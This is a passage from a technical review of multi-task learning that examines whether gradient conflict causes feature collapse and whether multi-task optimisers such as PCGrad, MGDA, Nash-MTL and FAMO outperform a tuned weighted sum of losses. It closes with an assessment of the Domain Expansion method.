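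Multi-task optimisers can also end at points where gradients cancel. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), which introduced Nash-MTL, proves under certain assumptions that the method approaches a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. On ShapeNet, Nash-MTL preserved all five targets, while the plain sum of the same losses made pose unreadable. If both runs converged, gradients cancelled in both, so cancellation alone would not distinguish the encoder that preserved pose from the one that didn't.

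Low effective rank does not require conflict between tasks either. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 recurrent networks on a single task, remembering stimuli on a circle and reproducing them after a delay. Before training, one of the networks needed about 40 principal components to cover 95% of its variance. With training, the networks typically settled into a low-dimensional ring of states. They attribute this collapse mainly to the networks' structure.

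### Frequent conflict in radiology networks

In *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write reports from chest X-rays while also learning clinical tasks such as disease classification. The cosine between the gradients for report writing and for the clinical tasks was negative in 53.8% of cases for one system, REVTAF, and in 49.8% for another, PromptMRG. They conclude that the tasks inherently conflict, and that the gradients cancel so much that training loses the energy to escape poor solutions.

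These percentages are close to what unrelated gradients would produce. The cosine between two random directions is negative about half the time and averages near zero. PromptMRG's average was 0.0027. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long as either, so there is no cancellation on average. Many strongly negative cosines, offset by strongly positive ones, would be more worrying than values that all lie near zero, but counting negative signs does not distinguish these cases.

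Zhang and colleagues then replaced the weighted sum with an optimiser that corrects the update's direction, adjusts its length (usually increasing it), and mixes part of the plain gradient back in. A clinical accuracy score rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points across eight systems. In two of the systems, they also removed the optimiser's parts one at a time, and removing the direction correction had a different effect in each.

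| System | Weighted sum | Full optimiser | Without direction correction | Without length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMRG | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.507 |
| DDaTR | 0.423 | 0.444 | 0.442 | 0.435 |

The gain disappeared without the direction correction for PromptMRG, but nearly all of it remained for DDaTR, so reducing conflict cannot have been the main source of DDaTR's gain. The differences are small, and the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues also say their theory currently goes further than their direct evidence. They compared ways of combining the tasks but did not compare joint training with single-task training, so the results do not show how much harm the conflict did.

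Conflict can also be fairly common where joint training works. *MTV* (2026) trained one image encoder on language, self-supervision, object location and depth. Gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of batches, depending on the pair of tasks, but average cosine similarities were positive, from 0.14 to 0.27, and adding objectives caused no clear trade-offs. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared multi-task with single-task training and found no evidence that badly aligned gradients are a problem specific to multi-task training. The main difference it found was in the gradients' lengths.

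Reported rates of conflict depend on how conflict is defined. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in vision networks and small language models but rare when large language models are trained. It counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the gradient of the total loss. Two equally long gradients with a cosine of −0.5 conflict under the definition of Yu and colleagues but not under this one, because a small gradient descent step on the total loss still lowers both tasks' losses.

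### Does conflict predict harm?

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained target tasks with different sets of auxiliary tasks. More gradient conflict was associated with worse measures of optimisation, but it had little or no correlation with performance on new data. If conflict caused most negative transfer, tasks with more of it should have performed worse on new data.

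In one experiment, the target task was to classify 25,000 pictures of clothing. Training on another 25,000 correctly labelled pictures improved test accuracy, while training on the same additional pictures with shuffled labels reduced it. In both cases, the difference from single-task training appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and it remained at equal training loss. If conflict had caused harm only by preventing the network from fitting the target's training data, the difference should have disappeared at equal loss.

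*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting pairs of gradients in every epoch and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. In *ForkMerge*, negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Replacing the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights produced a similar pattern, which suggests that an opposing gradient can help by limiting overfitting.

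*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, reporting a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training. It argues that gradients reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples, and that many mixed results come from datasets with almost no overlap. Even a strong correlation would not show whether conflict causes harm or merely occurs when tasks need different features.

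### Harm with almost perpendicular gradients

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) found marked harm from joint training despite almost no measured conflict between gradients. Kang trained small networks to predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness and whether it forms a glass. Joint training with a plain shared network lowered R², the share of variance explained, from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. The average cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients was −0.0002, and the other two pairs averaged 0.002.

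The abstract describes gradients misaligned by 66° to 75°. Kang calculated these angles from two simple formulas for how a property might depend on an element's concentration, and did not measure them during training. The 66° figure has no clear meaning because one of the integrals in its calculation is infinite. Even if the angles were accurate, gradients less than 90° apart would agree rather than conflict.

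The amount of data explains more of the damage than conflicting gradients do. Resistivity values were available for 52,388 alloys, but hardness values were available for only 800. When Kang reduced the resistivity data, joint training no longer made hardness predictions worse.

| Alloys with resistivity values | R² for hardness in joint training |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
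| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

Kang concludes that the larger task, resistivity, dominated training, but the opposite may also have happened. If the batches of 32 were drawn at random from the combined data, about 62% contained no hardness examples. The paper's formula averages each task's loss over its labelled examples, then multiplies the hardness loss by 65. Applied to each batch, this formula would give hardness about 25 times the weight of resistivity on average, all of it from the other 38% of batches and often from a single alloy. These intermittent, very large gradients could disturb the predictions for both properties. In a variant of the joint network, lower weights of about 10 were associated with a rise in hardness R² from 0.694 to 0.761.

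The imbalance also makes the cosines hard to interpret. The counts for the three properties add up to the total number of alloys, so apparently no alloy had two labels, and a batch without a hardness example has no hardness gradient to compare. PCGrad, which removes conflicting gradient components, raised hardness R² further, from 0.761 to 0.855, but lowered resistivity R² from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang takes this as proof of harmful conflict. Conflict can be harmful even with such small cosines, since at a cosine of −0.03 one task's gradient can still harm another task if it is more than 33 times as long as that task's gradient. But PCGrad also changes how much each task counts, so the improvement doesn't prove that conflict was harmful.

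Kang's most useful result on collapse comes from an encoder trained on resistivity alone. Kang froze this encoder and trained a new head on its features to predict hardness. The head reached an R² of 0.860, against 0.868 for a network trained on hardness from scratch. The features therefore contained nearly all the information the head needed, so learning resistivity did not have to erase hardness information. Kang does not report the same test on the jointly trained encoder, which would have shown whether that encoder's features were worse.

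### Aligned gradients, then damage

The cosine between two gradients compares them at one setting of the parameters, but training changes the parameters at every step. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They updated the model first on mathematics and then on chat, and measured how much the chat update reduced the probability of fixed answers to held-out mathematics problems. The two gradients were aligned at the start in 9 of 16 replicates, but the chat update still caused substantial damage in some of those 9.

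An example with one parameter shows how a chat step can raise the mathematics loss even when the two tasks' gradients agree at the start. Suppose the mathematics loss is θ² and θ starts at 1, where lowering θ would help both tasks. The mathematics step takes θ to 0.2, where the mathematics loss is 0.04. If the chat step then lowers θ by another 0.8, to −0.6, the mathematics loss rises to 0.36. The loss is curved, so its gradient changes as θ moves, and it changed sign when θ passed 0 during the chat step.

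In the fuller analysis, with 32 replicates, the amount of conflict at the starting point had a rank correlation of −0.19 with later damage. Calculating conflict separately for different parts of the network, so that opposing parts could not cancel out, predicted damage no better, with a correlation of −0.22. Lin and colleagues' measure had a correlation of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. It is based on words whose probability the first update lowered and the second raised again, and is large when both changes are large.

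The correlation for conflict is low partly because every aligned pair scores zero, so the score cannot rank those replicates by how well aligned they were. A larger chat update might also increase both the reversals and the damage, without one causing the other. The experiment updated only the model's last block and output layer, about 2.5% of the parameters, with one small step for each task. It shows that a gradient cosine at one point can miss harm across steps, but damage to output probabilities is not the same as information lost from a representation.

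These explanations for harm without conflict imply different remedies. If curvature or overshooting between steps causes the harm, smaller steps should reduce it. If one task's gradient is too large, rescaling it should help, even though the angle between the gradients stays the same. If a task has too little data, its training loss may be low while its error on new inputs stays high, and only more examples or less overfitting would help. The alloy results suggest both dominance by one task and scarce data, while the language-model results point to curvature and the order of updates.

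### An experiment that could settle it

To show that conflict causes collapse, one would have to remove it while keeping the loss weights and step size fixed, and then examine the features. Existing optimisers do not isolate the effect in this way. With two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's update is

(1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which is just another weighted sum. For gradients of lengths 10 and 1 with a cosine of −0.5, the weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.05 and 6. A better result for task 2 could come entirely from its larger weight. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, also suggest that many such methods act partly as regularisation.

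The ShapeNet encoder with the Set 2 losses would be a good test case. Nash-MTL's success there doesn't show which change mattered, because the method reweights the tasks as it trains. In a cleaner experiment, every run would start from the same parameters and use the same batches and nominal loss weights. Some runs would train on the plain sum of the losses, while others would remove the conflicting gradient components and then rescale each update to the length of the plain-sum update. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter separately, the rescaling has to come last. Removing conflict also changes the tasks' effective weights, so a third set of runs should use the average effective weights from the second set as fixed loss weights, without removing any conflicting components.

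One would then freeze the encoders and fit linear and nonlinear probes for pose, with an encoder trained on pose alone as the control. If the probes could recover pose only after the conflict had been removed, and this held over several random starts, conflict would be a cause of the loss. If the fixed reweighting preserved pose just as well, the original weighting of the objectives would be the better explanation. Probing copies of the encoder saved during training would also show whether any loss of pose coincided with conflict.

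## Do multi-task optimisers beat a well-tuned sum of losses?

A plain weighted sum of losses generally matches multi-task optimisers when researchers carefully tune its weights or regularisation, and it often takes far less time to train. However, in linear networks with too few shared features, some balanced trade-offs can't be reached with any choice of weights, and multi-task optimisers did better in a few recent experiments in robotics and generative modelling. Nearly all of this evidence consists of task scores, which only indirectly show what the shared features contain.

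### How the optimisers choose an update

At each step, a multi-task optimiser combines the task gradients g₁, …, g_M on the shared parameters into one update d. Training subtracts a small multiple of d from the parameters, and task i's loss falls roughly in proportion to gᵢ·d. Minimising the plain sum of losses gives d = g₁ + … + g_M.

Suppose two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum, (0.5, 0.5), has an inner product of 0.5 with g₁ and 0 with g₂. A small gradient descent step on the summed loss therefore lowers task 1's loss but leaves task 2's loss unchanged to first order.

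**PCGrad**, the method of Yu and colleagues, checks whether g₁·g₂ is negative. Here it is −0.5, so PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0) = (0, 0.5)

The update is their sum, (0.5, 1.0). Its inner product is still 0.5 with g₁ and is now 0.25 with g₂, so both losses fall. Part of the gain comes from the update being 58% longer than the plain sum. At equal length, the inner products would be 0.32 with g₁ and 0.16 with g₂, so task 2 would still gain, but task 1 would improve less than under the plain sum.

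With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. There, both projections are zero, so training stops even if the summed loss could still fall.

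**MGDA**, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It minimises

‖α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and a total of 1.

In the example, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the update (0.1, 0.3) makes equal progress on both tasks. MGDA stops if the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero, because no small step then lowers every loss to first order. Such a point is called Pareto stationary.

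**CAGrad**, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays close to the average gradient g₀. It chooses the d that makes the smallest gᵢ·d as large as possible, subject to

‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss when c = 0, and it takes MGDA's direction when c is very large. If c is below 1, it provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss. Plain training could also stop at any such point, though the two methods may reach different ones.

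**IMTL** has two parts. One chooses weights that add up to 1 and give d the same cosine with every gradient. The other learns a scaling factor for each loss that keeps the scaled losses near 1.

**Nash-MTL** treats choosing the update as a bargaining problem between the tasks. Among updates d of limited length, it picks the one that maximises the sum of ln(gᵢ·d) over all tasks, where gᵢ is the gradient for task i. The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients with weights αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·d), so a task that makes little progress gets a large weight.

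**FAMO** avoids computing separate gradients. Its update is proportional to

z₁g₁/L₁ + … + z_M g_M/L_M,

where the weights z add up to 1. After each step, FAMO compares how much each loss fell in relative terms and shifts weight towards the tasks that improved least. The example's two gradients do not determine its update, which also depends on the losses and on earlier steps.

| Method | Update d | g₁·d | g₂·d | Task 2's weight relative to task 1's |
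|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | (0.50, 1.00) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| MGDA | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.13, 0.38) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.50 |
| IMTL | (0.12, 0.29) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 1.41 |

Every update in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. Any fixed weight between 1 and 2 on task 2 would also lower both losses at this step. Unlike fixed weights, the optimisers can change the weighting during training, and this has to improve results enough to justify their extra computation.

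IMTL and Nash-MTL give the same update direction for any two tasks whose gradients are not exactly opposed, because both weight each gradient by the inverse of its length. This makes one result from Huang and colleagues puzzling. On Rotated MNIST, which has two targets, IMTL kept the angle readable under the contrastive digit loss but Nash-MTL did not. If Huang and colleagues applied the standard update rules, the difference must come from step length, implementation details or chance.

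### What the extra gradients cost

The plain sum and FAMO need one backward pass per step. The other methods need a separate gradient for each task, which for M tasks can mean M backward passes and M times the memory for gradients. MGDA and IMTL can save time by using gradients with respect to the feature vector instead of all the shared parameters, and CAGrad can compute gradients for only a sample of the tasks.

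The slowdown from multi-task optimisers varies widely. Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on a problem with 40 tasks, but only 30% longer on a street-scene dataset. In reinforcement learning with 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

### The challenge from equal weights

Kurin and colleagues argued that earlier papers had underestimated the plain sum of losses. They gave every loss a weight of 1 and compared this baseline with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, random loss weights, and GradDrop, which randomly drops gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. They used standard regularisation and repeated their runs. In the supervised experiments they chose models using validation data and reported test scores, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation scores.

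On Multi-MNIST, where a network has to name two overlapping handwritten digits, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped over ten runs. The same was true over three runs on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. These results give little support to the large gains in earlier papers, although overlapping intervals do not prove that the methods are equally good, and three runs could easily miss a small difference.

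For reinforcement learning, Kurin and colleagues used Meta-World, in which one network controls a simulated robot arm in 10 or 50 tasks. They stored more past experience, penalised large weights in the policy network and changed how they normalised rewards. The plain sum then matched the optimisers on 10 tasks, where previous papers had found PCGrad better. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. All of the IMTL runs crashed. The reported scores are the best success rates reached during training, not results selected using held-out data as in the supervised comparison.

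Kurin and colleagues suggest that multi-task optimisers act as regularisers. When they trained on CelebA without dropout or weight penalties, the plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum and then began to overfit. The optimisers overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with a penalty on large weights. MGDA and IMTL also ended further from a stationary point of the summed loss, so they had not fully minimised it.

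This limits what we can learn about collapse from CelebA. If 40 heads can fit almost all the training labels, the encoder has kept the information about those labels, at least for the training images. Equal scores on CelebA therefore do not show whether the optimisers would help an encoder that fails to fit a task, as the plain-sum encoder apparently did with pose on ShapeNet. Kurin and colleagues also did not test CAGrad, Nash-MTL or FAMO.

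### Tuned weights and tuned learning rates

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, but by tuning the loss weights. They trained networks to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the networks small so that the languages would compete. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 plain-sum models, combining nine weightings with six learning rates, and gave every optimiser the same batch size and number of steps.

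The right way to judge such a sweep is by its Pareto front, the set of results in which neither language can improve without the other getting worse. MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and the other optimisers all produced results on the same front as the plain sum. In most runs, their loss weights barely changed during training, so they behaved much like a sum with fixed weights.

When Romanian, with about 610,000 training examples, was trained alongside French, with 41 million, the plain sum of losses did better than the optimisers on new text. A single weighting of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on both languages. The optimisers weighted the two losses nearly equally and generalised markedly worse.

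Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but Xin and colleagues disagree. The segmentation loss on Cityscapes is about ten times the depth loss, and most of the best plain-sum models in Xin and colleagues' work gave segmentation less than a fifth of the total weight. Kurin and colleagues also allowed a different checkpoint for each metric, which makes it easier for one training run to look good on every task.

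The choice of learning rates distorted comparisons even more. Xin and colleagues simulated a common search that tries three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of this grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Researchers can therefore repeat their runs, report a small spread across seeds and still credit their method with a gain that came from a lucky grid. On CelebA, published error rates for the plain sum ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%, while the plain sum, MGDA and PCGrad differed by only 0.3 points in the team's own tests.

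Computing separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with the plain sum of losses, ran at roughly the same reduced speed and improved the trade-off for both languages. If a shared network is short of capacity, a larger network may be a better use of the extra computing time.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, gave the strongest theoretical argument against relying on a weighted sum of losses. They studied the kind of linear network that Wu, Zhang and Ré analysed, with k tasks and a shared layer of q features. When q is smaller than k, there may be Pareto-optimal solutions that no choice of loss weights can reach.

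For example, suppose three targets have equal variance, each pair has a correlation of −0.2, and the network has one shared feature. The feature can explain 36% of the variance of every target, or 80% of one target and 20% of each of the others. The 36% solution is Pareto optimal, since no other feature explains more of one target without explaining less of another. However, each target is favoured by one of three 80–20–20 solutions, and averaged over those three solutions, 40% of each target's variance is explained. For any set of weights, at least one of them must therefore score better than the 36% solution, so training to the optimum of the weighted sum never produces the 36% solution.

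For a single shared feature, Hu and colleagues prove that weights can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some targets can leave no two negatively correlated. Under technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. The condition fails in the example because flipping one target's sign still leaves the other two negatively correlated. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, it would hold half the time for three tasks and one time in 64 for five. A similar condition applies when the layer has one feature fewer than there are tasks, but the cases in between remain open.

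Hu and colleagues then fitted a one-feature network to three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions gathered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks. Two versions of MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle.

The theorem establishes a limit on weighted sums, but it does not support the view that collapse is a compromise that serves no task well. In the example, the compromise is the 36% solution, which the weighted sum cannot reach. The weighted sum instead favours some tasks and neglects others, as it did on ShapeNet. Whether the compromise is better depends on what the network is for.

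Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the weighted sum but training several networks with different loss weights and picking one at random for each input. In the example, choosing among the three 80–20–20 networks would explain 40% of each target on average, more than the balanced network does. This requires storing several networks. They do not claim that any one optimiser solves the problem in general, and they say it is unclear whether their results carry over to nonlinear networks.

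### Finding good weights in one run

A drawback of a tuned sum is that someone has to find good weights. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of good weights that can be measured during training. Across 19 sets of weights, the best-performing networks had task gradients of similar length, losses of similar size, and a low condition number. The condition number is the largest singular value of the matrix of gradients divided by the smallest, and it equals 1 when the gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The angle between gradients was a poor guide to performance.

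Their method finds the loss weights during the first fifth of training. Every 50 steps, it calculates which weights would have given the best value of a chosen measure, such as the condition number, and uses them for the next 50 steps. It then averages the last ten sets of weights and uses that average for the rest of training.

The baselines were single-task networks, equal weights, a search over 20 sets of weights and ten optimisers. The datasets were Cityscapes, NYUv2 (indoor scenes) and NuScenes (a large driving dataset). The table gives the average percentage drop in performance compared with the single-task networks, so negative numbers are improvements. FairGrad, a newer optimiser, treats the update as a problem of fair allocation. Smooth Tchebycheff training replaces the sum with a smooth version of the largest weighted loss, so in theory it can reach balanced trade-offs that a sum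 misses.

| Method | Cityscapes | NuScenes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.62 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 sets of weights | −1.42 | −0.44 | −6.73 |
| AutoScale, condition number | −0.03 | −0.37 | −5.67 |
| FAMO | −0.92 | 2.87 | −1.73 |
| IMTL | 0.71 | 0.63 | −3.32 |
| FairGrad | 0.65 | 0.67 | −6.35 |
| PCGrad | 10.07 | 4.41 | −1.04 |
| MGDA | 22.88 | 5.57 | 0.11 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 4.92 | 1.35 | −0.29 |

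The searched weights came first on all three datasets. A best-of-20 score benefits from luck as well as from better weights, and the tables give no spread over repeated runs, so narrow leads such as the one over FairGrad on NYUv2 may not be real. The 12-point gap between equal and searched weights on Cityscapes is much harder to attribute to luck. The single-task network scored 66.73 on segmentation, compared with 54.16 for equal weights and 66.27 for searched weights. Nearly all of the negative transfer on that task was therefore weak in *ForkMerge*'s sense, because better weights removed it.

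A method can improve the average and still do worse on one task. On NYUv2, the searched weights raised the segmentation score from 40.14 to 44.25, but the median error in estimating surface angles grew from 17.47 to 18.41 degrees. MGDA kept that error at 17.64 degrees, but its segmentation score fell to 32.20. A reader who cares mainly about one task may reasonably prefer a method with a worse average.

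### Where the optimisers still win

The best recent evidence for a multi-task optimiser comes from robotics. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran each method ten times on their own version of Meta-World. With 50 tasks, plain training succeeded 63.3% of the time and FAMO 74.5%, and the confidence intervals were far apart. CAGrad reached 67.7%, but PCGrad did worse than plain training, at 59.7%.

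Plain training reached 74.0% when each task had its own output head, which is about as well as FAMO did. The difficulty may therefore have been in the single shared head and not in the features beneath it, though without probes this is a guess. With ten tasks, no optimiser clearly helped, and CAGrad did worse than plain training. On a second set of tasks, in which a four-legged robot crosses obstacles, the three optimisers were within about 1.5 points of plain training. Joshi and colleagues conclude that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance, which is hard to reconcile with the results for PCGrad and CAGrad.

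*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied multi-task optimisers to single tasks that have several losses. A normalised form of MGDA cut a standard measure of error in reconstructed face images from 79.0 to 46.6. In a search for drug-like molecules, multi-objective training raised the share that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. The effects are large, but the baseline was a weighted sum with fixed weights, and better weights might have closed some of the gap. In image classification with very uneven classes, most of the gain came from giving each class its own loss and simply adding the losses. One optimiser improved an image model with five losses but made a similar model with three losses worse.

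Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, draw new random loss weights for every batch and feed them to the later layers as an extra input. This lets one network offer many trade-offs between objectives, with about as much compute as ordinary training. They report better multi-task results than both standard training and specialised optimisers. The method can use a weighted sum, so their result challenges the use of fixed weights more than the use of sums. According to their theory, the random weights push the early layers towards features that the objectives share and suppress features that only one objective needs. This could improve generalisation, but it could also erase features that an unusual task depends on, so the early layers would be worth probing.

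### What a fair test of collapse needs

A test of whether an optimiser prevents collapse needs more than the usual table of scores:

- **Single-task controls.** These should use the same kind of loss as the joint network.
- **Tuned weights.** The plain sum should get as much tuning as its rivals. This matters especially for ShapeNet. Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change Nash-MTL's update, so Huang and colleagues compared a method that ignores the weights with a sum that depends on them entirely.
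- **Several random starts.** If a method loses the pose in half of its runs, three runs will all agree one time in four.
- **Equal compute.** On NuScenes, a PCGrad step took 1.17 seconds and a plain step 0.45, so one PCGrad run costs as much as 2.6 plain runs. But a search over 20 sets of weights costs nearly eight PCGrad runs, and a fair comparison has to count that too.
- **Held-out selection.** Weights, learning rates and checkpoints should be chosen on validation data, with the final scores from a separate test set.
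- **Probes.** Both linear and nonlinear probes should test the frozen encoder.

| Study | Single-task control | Tuned weights | Repeated runs | Compute | Held-out selection | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | No spread given | Not compared | Unclear | Linear only |
| Kurin and colleagues | No | Equal weights only | Yes | Run times compared | Supervised tests only | No |
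| Xin and colleagues | No | Yes | In part | Equal steps, plus larger networks | In the vision tests | No |
| Yang, Ikemura and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No spread given | Time per step compared | Unclear | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Equal experience | Average of the last epochs | No |

None of the five studies meets all six requirements. Those that compared against tuned weights did not examine the features, and the only study that examined them reports a single pair of weights. The missing experiment would be small for ShapeNet. Training the plain sum with seven weights on the class losses and five random starts each would take 35 runs on 30,000 images, and every encoder could then be probed for pose. If some of those weights preserve the pose as well as Nash-MTL did, the collapse on ShapeNet came from badly chosen weights.

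## Does giving each task its own direction prevent collapse?

Giving each task its own direction in the feature space kept every target readable on the three image datasets Huang and colleagues tested, whichever losses they used. This is probably because a loss confined to one direction no longer penalises differences that other tasks need. The experiments don't show that the directions have to be perpendicular, and even perpendicular directions don't stop the tasks' gradients from conflicting on the encoder's parameters.

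### One axis for each task

Huang and colleagues call their method Domain Expansion. It keeps the encoder as it is and changes what each loss receives. The first two steps below take place once per epoch (one pass through the training data), and the last two for every batch:

1. Run the encoder on a large sample of training images, and compute the mean feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
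2. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions, and assign one to each task, starting with those along which the features vary most.
3. Project each feature vector f onto the axis vₘ of each task m.
4. Compute each task's loss on its own projection, and add up the weighted losses.

The projection, which Huang and colleagues call orthogonal pooling, is

fₘ = vₘvₘᵀ(f − μ).

The projection for task m still has 2,048 entries, but it lies on the same line for every image, so it is determined by a single number, the coordinate aₘ = vₘᵀ(f − μ). For task m, the distance between two images is the absolute difference between their coordinates. After training, each task's linear head takes only that task's projection as input.

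With the plain sum of losses, any difference in pose between two views of the same chair increased the contrastive loss for category. In Domain Expansion, the two views can have the same category coordinate and different azimuth coordinates without affecting the category loss. This removes what is probably the main cause of the lost pose information on ShapeNet.

Eigenvectors have no fixed order or sign, so the axes can swap places between epochs. If the features have a variance of 2.0 along azimuth's axis and 1.9 along elevation's, a little training can reverse the order, and the azimuth loss would then act on the axis that stores elevation. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues pair the new axes with the old ones after each epoch, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching, and flip signs where necessary.

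With matching, the cosine similarity between successive axes ended at 0.99 for all five tasks. Without it, the similarity was 0.98 for identity, 0.49 for azimuth, and 0.03 to 0.05 for the other three. Huang and colleagues do not report how accurate the heads were without matching, so it is unclear how much the tasks depend on matching.

Estimating the covariance also requires a large sample. A training batch of 256 images can vary in at most 255 independent directions in a 2,048-dimensional space. A tenth of the training set was enough to match the results from the whole set.

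### Large gains in geometry, smaller gains in prediction

The table compares Domain Expansion with the plain sum, FAMO, Nash-MTL and IMTL on ShapeNet. The last column takes the best of those four methods separately for each number, so it doesn't describe any single encoder. As before, Set 1 uses ranking losses throughout, and Set 2 uses contrastive losses for category and identity.

| Losses | Measure | Domain Expansion | Best of the other four |
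|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Spearman, angles | 0.95, 0.87, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.41, 0.42 |
| Set 1 | V-measure, classes | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.39, 0.28 |
| Set 1 | Mean error, angles | 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Set 1 | Accuracy, classes | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.79 |
| Set 2 | Spearman, angles | 0.95, 0.87, 0.85 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.39 |
| Set 2 | V-measure, classes | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.00 |
| Set 2 | Mean error, angles | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.09 |
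| Set 2 | Accuracy, classes | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Domain Expansion improved prediction substantially in Set 1, where no other method kept both the angles and the classes well. In Set 2, Nash-MTL already kept all five targets. Domain Expansion cut Nash-MTL's azimuth error from about 7 degrees to 4 and matched it on the other two angles, but misidentified about 6% of objects instead of 1%.

Results on the other two datasets were similar. With ranking losses on the gaze photographs, Domain Expansion identified the participant 99% of the time, compared with 85% for the best alternative, and predicted gaze as well as the plain sum did. On rotated digits, it was only slightly better than IMTL, with a digit accuracy of 0.88 versus 0.87 and the same angle error.

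Domain Expansion's most useful property may be that the choice of loss hardly affects its results. Its azimuth error went from 0.08 in Set 1 to 0.07 in Set 2, while the plain sum's rose from 0.12 to 0.77.

The differences in geometry are much larger, but both geometric measures favour the method. Its Spearman correlations apparently compare distances along each task's own axis, and the ranking loss trains that coordinate to follow the target. A fair comparison would also give the other encoders a direction for each task, which a linear head already supplies. Nash-MTL's azimuth head in Set 2 had an average error of 0.12 radians. If its errors are roughly Gaussian, distances between its outputs would correlate at about 0.95 with distances in azimuth, as high as Domain Expansion's score.

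The V-measure has the same problem, since identity can form clusters along its own axis even when category dominates the distances between whole vectors. High scores on these measures show that the information lies along a known axis, which makes the features easier to interpret. They do not show that other encoders lost the information.

### Rebuilding a feature vector from its labels

Huang and colleagues also say that concepts can be added and subtracted in the space. In the composition test, they predict image q's feature vector from image p by adding the difference between the two images' labels and inverting the heads. On ShapeNet, Domain Expansion's average cosine similarity was 0.95 in Set 1 and 0.93 in Set 2, while no other method exceeded 0.42.

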